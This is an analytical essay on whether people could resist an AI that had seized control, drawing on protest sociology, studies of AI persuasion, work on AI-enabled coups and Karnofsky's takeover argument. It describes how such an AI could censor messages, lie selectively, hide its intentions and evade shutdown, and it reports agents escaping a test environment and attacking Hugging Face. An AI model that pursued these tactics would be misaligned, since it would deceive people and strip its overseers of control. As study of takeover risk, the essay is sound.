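A coalition like this can grow quickly because nurses, parents and climate activists can all join it for their own reasons. It may also break up easily. Google could satisfy many parents by changing a default setting, and a developer could satisfy a town by paying for its own electricity. An AI system acting to avoid resistance could settle all these complaints one at a time without giving up any control.

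### The case that open warnings would unite people

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled the area. In *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) found that the accident had turned people in the surrounding towns who had never protested into activists. He called it a "suddenly imposed grievance". That May, at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington.

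People who expect a visible loss of control to unite the public can point to this. They can also point out that most rulers have supporters who share their religion, party or region and will defend them, while an AI system that disobeyed everybody would start with no such group. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, were both demanding federal action on AI, and heads of AI companies were asking to slow down. The small crowds of 2026 don't refute this view, because OpenAI contained its agents and nobody had to leave home. If the agents had cut off a large city's power and kept it off, people would have felt the harm and nobody would have wanted to defend the culprit.

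The argument depends on the system becoming visible while people can still act. The claim that no one would defend the system is also less certain than it sounds, since anyone whose income or medical treatment depended on it would have reason to.

### The case that there would be nothing to see

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a slower failure in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and raise reported satisfaction more easily than it can help people live well. In his scenario, as such systems take over more decisions, the measurements keep improving while people gradually lose what the measurements were meant to track. Christiano expects people to become richer for a while, and informed people to disagree honestly about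 whether anything is wrong. He expects that by the time they agree, nobody will understand the systems well enough to correct them.

The second half of the essay does include a visible disaster. Some AI systems turn out to have been seeking influence, and during a crisis such as a war, many of them stop behaving well at the same time. By then people already depend on them, so the visible warning comes after people have lost control.

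*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Companies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. Each time an AI replaces a person, that need shrinks a little. A firm that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to please its voters. Nobody has to intend the result, and each step benefits somebody. In Snow and Benford's terms, people would struggle to name a culprit or a remedy.

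Some of the polling fits this account well. In the ABC poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. In the year before March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share who used it to research topics rose from 37 to 51 percent. Many people seem to disapprove of AI and use it anyway.

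The same polls suggest that people would notice, since a majority had turned against AI before it had harmed most of them. A slow change also gives people time to respond, as voters did in November when they blocked data centres. It is less clear that they would respond to the right thing, because blocking a data centre in one county mostly moves it to another. Kulveit and colleagues would add that voters can respond this way only while elections still affect what happens.

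### When power keeps people from seeing a grievance

People might also fail to see a grievance because somebody had shaped what they want. The sociologist Steven Lukes (1974) made this argument in *Power: A Radical View*. The plainest form of power is winning an open fight, and a subtler form is keeping a matter off the agenda so that no fight occurs. Lukes thought "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power" was to prevent people from having a grievance at all.

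One of his examples comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and employed many of its residents. Crenson found that the company hardly needed to argue against regulation, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the subject.

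Lukes' student John Gaventa (1980) looked for evidence of this kind of power in *Power and Powerlessness*, a study of a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had bought most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century. By the 1970s the valley was still very poor, although its coal had made others rich, and people rarely challenged the company. It had long controlled jobs and houses, so anyone who complained could lose both. Earlier revolts had failed, and Gaventa argues that repeated defeat led people to stop thinking of their situation as something they could change.

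An obvious objection to Lukes and Gaventa is that they claim to know people's real interests better than the people do. A miner who says he has no quarrel with the company may mean it. Gaventa replied by looking at what happened when the company's hold weakened. If the miners had been content, they would presumably have stayed quiet, but when residents got outside help in the 1970s, they formed organisations and challenged the company over land and taxes. The test is sensible, but its result is imperfect because the outsiders who made it safer to complain may also have brought new complaints.

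The political scientist James Scott reads such cases differently in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He thinks powerless people are rarely fooled. They complain among themselves but act in public as if they accept their position, because doing otherwise is dangerous. If Scott is right about a quiet population, people already have the grievance an uprising needs and only have to discover that they share it, whereas if Lukes is right they would first have to change their minds.

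The objection to Lukes also applies to people who campaign about AI. If a woman is happy with a life that AI systems run for her, a campaigner who tells her she has lost something important is claiming to know her interests better than she does. He could claim less by telling her that nobody can switch the systems off and asking whether she is still happy, which she can answer herself.

### Persuasion and attachment

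An AI system would have better tools for shaping opinion than a coal company did. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

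Outside an experiment, people can quickly close a conversation with a chatbot, and they hear from friends who disagree with it. A donation is a single decision, but keeping a laid-off worker content would mean contradicting what she sees every day. However, no experiment has tested a system that talks to a person daily for years, knows her history and chooses her news. Agents posing as ordinary people could strengthen its influence by making her think everyone else is satisfied. People who opposed the system could also use AI to persuade others, if they had access to one that would help them.

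Some people become attached to AI systems without anyone persuading them to. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users objected that they had lost a friend or a trusted helper, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. These users felt harmed, knew which company to blame and had a simple remedy to demand. They organised to keep an AI system, and they succeeded faster than most of the protesters of 2026. But they were a small minority of ChatGPT's users, and some just preferred the older model's writing.

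*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study was also too short to show whether dependence would make anyone defend a system against their neighbours.

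### If people are content

If most people under an AI system were content, they would have no reason to falsify their preferences, and there would be no hidden opposition for a cascade to reveal. Accurate news about public opinion would then help the system by showing objectors how few they were.

Some quiet people would be resigned instead. They would like the systems gone but think that's impossible. They would say so if asked, but they could still join a cascade, since a large crowd would be evidence that change is possible. A sign at the July march that read "AI is not inevitable" was aimed at them.

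People can also be content because others before them pretended to be. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that when people stop voicing an objection, others stop hearing the reasons for it. A generation later, many people don't hold the objection even privately, because they have never heard anyone make it. Chatbots and feeds could have the same effect without making anyone afraid to speak, if they never raised the subject.

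People who were content, resigned or frightened would look alike from outside, and a poll run by the system couldn't be trusted to tell them apart. Gaventa's test would be to see what people do when the system's hold weakens, for example during a long breakdown. Some might use the time to talk about living without the system, while others would probably ask for it back, as the users of GPT-4o did.

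## What an AI in control would have that governments lack, and what it would lack

The coal company in the valley Gaventa studied needed managers and rent collectors, and the governments in the other cases needed censors, informers and soldiers. Any of these people could refuse to help, and in several uprisings enough of them did. An AI in control might need far fewer people to help it. But the people under its control would still live near one another and notice some things for themselves, such as a power cut.

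### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that "disempowerment" by AI could mean:

- domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food or shelter;
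- disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the course of civilisation.

People could live comfortably and still be disenfranchised, and an uprising would be hardest to start under those conditions. Incapacitated people would have an obvious grievance but perhaps little strength to act on it.

A very capable AI wouldn't necessarily do any of this. Bales points out that one party can gain power without taking it from anyone else, as a researcher who cures cancer does. He expects the severe forms of taking power mainly from systems with long-term, large-scale goals. A system that has to judge one share trade in the next minute wouldn't benefit from controlling the news, but one that has to make as much money as possible indefinitely might. Bales calls it an open question whether future systems will have such goals, and considers the existing arguments speculative.

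Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. By that definition, a population that could still rise up and win has not permanently lost power.

### Work that used to take people

The table compares what governments needed people for in the earlier cases with what AI systems have done so far. The last column lists what an AI in control would need beyond that. Nobody has demonstrated any of it at national scale.

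| Task | Who did it for governments | What AI has done | What control would also take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding calls to organise | Tens of thousands of Chinese censors | Told criticism from organising in a test | Access to everyone's messages |
| Choosing what people see | Editors, who gave everyone the same paper | Reranked the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers by meaning | A good estimate of each person's threshold |
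| Changing minds | Propaganda offices that posted slogans | Out-argued champion debaters in experiments | Influence that lasts for years and survives talk with neighbours |
| Using force | Soldiers and police | Broken into computer systems | Robots, or people who obey |

The first task shows how much labour AI could save. If 50 million people each sent 40 messages a day, they would send two billion in total. A censor who read one message every five seconds for eight hours would get through 5,760, so reading them all would take almost 350,000 censors. A language model could read them for about $10,000 a day if each message took 50 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and a million tokens cost ten cents, a price some small models had reached by 2025.

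Reading messages is easier than judging them. If 2,000 of the two billion messages are about planning a protest, and the model wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will raise about two million false alarms a day. No police force could follow those up. A system that only delayed the flagged messages wouldn't have to, because the average person would have a message wrongly delayed only once every 25 days, and most people would blame the phone company. The system could also read the rest of each conversation to discard most of the false alarms. These numbers are invented, and a model's error rate on real messages in many languages could be much worse.

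A system that needed no committee could also act within seconds, whereas Chinese censors often took hours to delete a post. Speed would help it stop messages, but governments have not always failed because they were slow. In Leipzig the authorities had a week to prepare for each march. On 9 October they had not decided to shoot, and they weren't confident that their forces in the street would carry out such an order.

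### Soldiers who change sides

In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on the crowds one Sunday and began to mutiny the next morning. In Moscow in 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit never carried out the planned assault on the White House. But a single refusal is rarely enough. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the leadership replaced him, and other soldiers fired on the protesters.

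*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The paper counted security forces as defecting only when they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, such defections more than quadrupled the odds of success.

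For nonviolent campaigns alone, Stephan and Chenoweth write that defections make success 46 times likelier, but 46 is a ratio of odds. A campaign with 1-to-2 odds of success would go to about 23-to-1, which raises its probability of success from 33 to 96 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, since it comes from 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' review of their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, quotes a more modest result, that defections raise the probability of success by 60 percent.

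None of this proves that defections cause success. Soldiers may change sides because they can see who is winning, and a huge crowd could persuade soldiers to defect while also bringing down the government in other ways. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their data can't establish causes, partly because each campaign appears only once, at its peak. They had expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect.

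Stephan and Chenoweth's figures also show that uprisings can win without soldiers defecting. Defections occurred in 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded without them. Many of the 1989 revolutions succeeded this way, and Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may have changed sides instead.

Pressure from abroad did much to end Indonesia's occupation of East Timor, which it had invaded in 1975. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded it, and the next year the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesian officers. After Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, fell in 1998, his successor came under heavy international pressure and allowed a referendum, in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. Indonesia's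 soldiers had obeyed orders, but its government needed other governments' money and goodwill. An AI might face the same pressure if it controlled one country, but not if it controlled every country.

### Machines that don't refuse

If machines did the soldiers' work, there would be no soldiers to change sides. This is the central worry of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and the report argues that this need spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, the head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that no security test detected, or a few officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.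 The report concludes that a very small group, or one person, could then seize power even in an established democracy.

No government has yet put down an uprising with machines alone, so the argument depends on capabilities that may not arrive. Partial automation would also matter. A ruler who needs 10,000 technicians instead of half a million soldiers can choose the most loyal and pay them well, rather than take more or less whoever joins. But each technician could do more damage by refusing orders than a soldier could.

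Soldiers also have different thresholds. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing to fire, at least one will almost certainly refuse, and others may follow. If 1,000 robots run copies of one model that all make the same choice, and the model has a 1 percent chance of refusing, there is a 99 percent chance that none will refuse. Both calculations are simplified, because real soldiers influence one another and copies of a model can behave differently in different situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 500 of the 1,200 didn't take part, though that doesn't mean they refused.

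Copies that think alike could also refuse together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, to test models for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the strongest systems among several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup would serve the same purpose as a soldier who refuses to shoot. But its refusal would protect people only while nobody could retrain the model, and would be little help against an AI seizing power for itself.

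### Whose orders?

An AI serving a small group and an AI acting for itself might run the feeds and the phones in the same way, but the difference would still matter to people who wanted to resist. People can identify the members of a ruling group and blame them. Those members can quarrel, lose their nerve or accept a deal, and they eventually die. If an AI answered to nobody, resisters might have only the AI to bargain with, and there might be no person whose change of heart could stop it. Bales's definition doesn't count humanity as disenfranchised under a single dictator, because a human still makes the decisions, even if nobody else has a say in them.

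The first situation could also turn into the second. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. Because most people would oppose the plotters, the plotters would have few people to check what their AI was doing and would have to trust it. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the AI has aims of its own.

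Evidence about AI and political control so far comes mostly from systems that serve human institutions. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six of them, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found features that can enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. One was that officials didn't follow the rules on human oversight, so the oversight had little effect. That weakens the hope that keeping people involved will preserve the possibility of refusal, since an official who approves whatever the system recommends doesn't make refusal any more likely. They chose the six systems partly because public documents about them existed, so the systems may not be typical.

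### What everyone would still see

On the night of 13 July 1977, New York City lost electricity. Looting broke out in many neighbourhoods within hours, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. Nobody had to be told that the alarms were off and the police overstretched, because everyone was experiencing the same blackout. A blackout, an empty shop or a dry tap creates common knowledge without any message that an AI system could remove. The bread queues in Petrograd and the phone shutdown in Egypt had much the same effect.

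A blackout doesn't create a grievance or a plan. When New York lost power in November 1965, there was very little looting. The city was poorer and hotter during the 1977 blackout, which may explain why there was more looting then.

People who share a blackout may not know what caused it. When power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, millions of people noticed at once, but rumours of a cyberattack spread that day, and the Spanish government took about seven weeks to publish its explanation. An AI in control could tell one district that a storm caused a blackout and another that saboteurs did. It could also try to prevent shared hardship by keeping the power on and the shops stocked. People would get some benefit from this, because the AI would be less free to take electricity or land for its own purposes.

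People could also still talk in person and see things for themselves. The Stasi, with some 90,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, couldn't stop friends in Leipzig from going to the marches together. An AI could listen in far more places, since most people carry a microphone and many homes contain several, and it could pay or threaten people to inform. It is hard to say how much this would change. The Stasi knew that people were discontented and where they met on Mondays, and the government still failed to stop the marches. An AI with reliable forces might make better use of the same knowledge.

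### Distrust

People discount a source once they know who controls it, as viewers of East German television news did. An AI system that lied constantly would soon persuade nobody.

An AI that rarely lied would be harder to resist. It could be accurate about things people relied on it for every day and could check, such as bus times, prices and medical advice, and lie only about distant events they couldn't check. Someone who had found it right 999 times would have good reason to believe the 1,000th answer, even if that answer was a lie and the only one that mattered to an uprising. To doubt it, she would also need to know that the system was controlled, and nobody may have told her.

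Complete distrust wouldn't necessarily help an uprising, since people would also ignore true news of a march. A state that wants people to fight a war or turn out for rallies needs them to believe at least some of what it tells them, but an AI that only wanted them to stay at home wouldn't need them to believe it.

### Whether it would still need workers

A general strike puts pressure on a ruler who needs the strikers' work. AI systems in 2026 depend on people to make chips, repair power lines and replace broken servers, so an AI that took control now would be vulnerable to a strike.

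Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which an AI system can hold power over people but still needs workers or could be threatened by resistance. A mass uprising has the most leverage in this zone. Less capable systems are too weak to hold power. More capable ones gain little from human labour and face little threat from human resistance, so they have little reason to control people, though they might still take resources that people need.

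He isn't sure that the zone exists. Any system strong enough to take control might already be able to do without people, or it might pass through the zone too quickly for people to organise. If AI improves gradually, and robots improve more slowly than software, the zone could last for years, but nobody has good evidence about its length.

An AI may also be better off paying people to work than forcing them. Countries often find it easier to trade with their neighbours than to conquer them, and Bales thinks an AI might reason similarly, particularly if people could retaliate with AI systems of their own. Well-paid workers would have less reason to strike. They might also have less to complain about, although he notes that critics accuse lenders of using some human trade deals to gain power over borrowers.

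### Could AIs defeat everyone combined?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a capable person. He sets aside whether they would want to and asks only what would happen if they tried. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or confined. His argument goes roughly as follows:

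1. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. Whoever develops the first AI that can do any job a human could do remotely could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.
3. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them.
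4. They could protect themselves from being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work.
5. From there they could build or take over enough weapons to win.

The second step is arithmetic, but it relies on a forecasting model's estimates of how much computing a human-level system would need. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as he assumed, there would still be tens of millions of copies, more than any army has soldiers. The fourth and fifth steps are the least certain. OpenAI's agents did escape their test environment in 2026 and work together, but the company stopped them, and they had no base that it couldn't reach. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step in a chain like this doesn't support the others. Remote workers, however many, would also need factories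 and mines, which they would have to control from a distance or persuade people to run.

Karnofsky answers the objection that people would see warning signs by comparing AIs to rebels who hide their intentions, and humans to the government they surprise. In a civil war or revolution, he says, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to act together and win. AIs could likewise behave well until enough of them could act at once.

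One reader replied that, by the same comparison, humans who saw a takeover coming could start fighting just as quickly. The reader argued that they would have an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone, while people in civil wars have competing interests. The reader didn't think this was a strong objection, since humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from perfect.

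The earlier cases give two further reasons for doubt. Ana and Ben had identical interests, but both went to work on Saturday because neither could be sure what the other would do. The Hong Kong students shared a cause, but some stayed at home when they learned that others would go. The reader also assumed that people would recognise the takeover, but if they lost influence gradually, there might be no clear moment when they would recognise it.

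The reader also asked why the AIs would cooperate. If each pursues its own goal to the limit, even a small difference between goals could set them against one another. Karnofsky replied that the answer is unclear, but that AIs developed by very similar methods could well have more in common with one another than with humans. The attack on Hugging Face gives his view some support, since hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together. But they all came from one company's tests, so the attack is weak evidence about whether systems built by rival companies would cooperate.

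Bales thinks people might form alliances with some AI systems against others. A second system outside the first one's control could be most useful to an uprising as a source of news, much as West German television gave East Germans news that their government didn't control. People would have to work out whether the second system was independent, and its interests might match theirs only while the rivalry lasted. Rivalry between AI systems might also help people without putting them back in control, just as wars between humans may sometimes have benefited animals but have left humans in charge.
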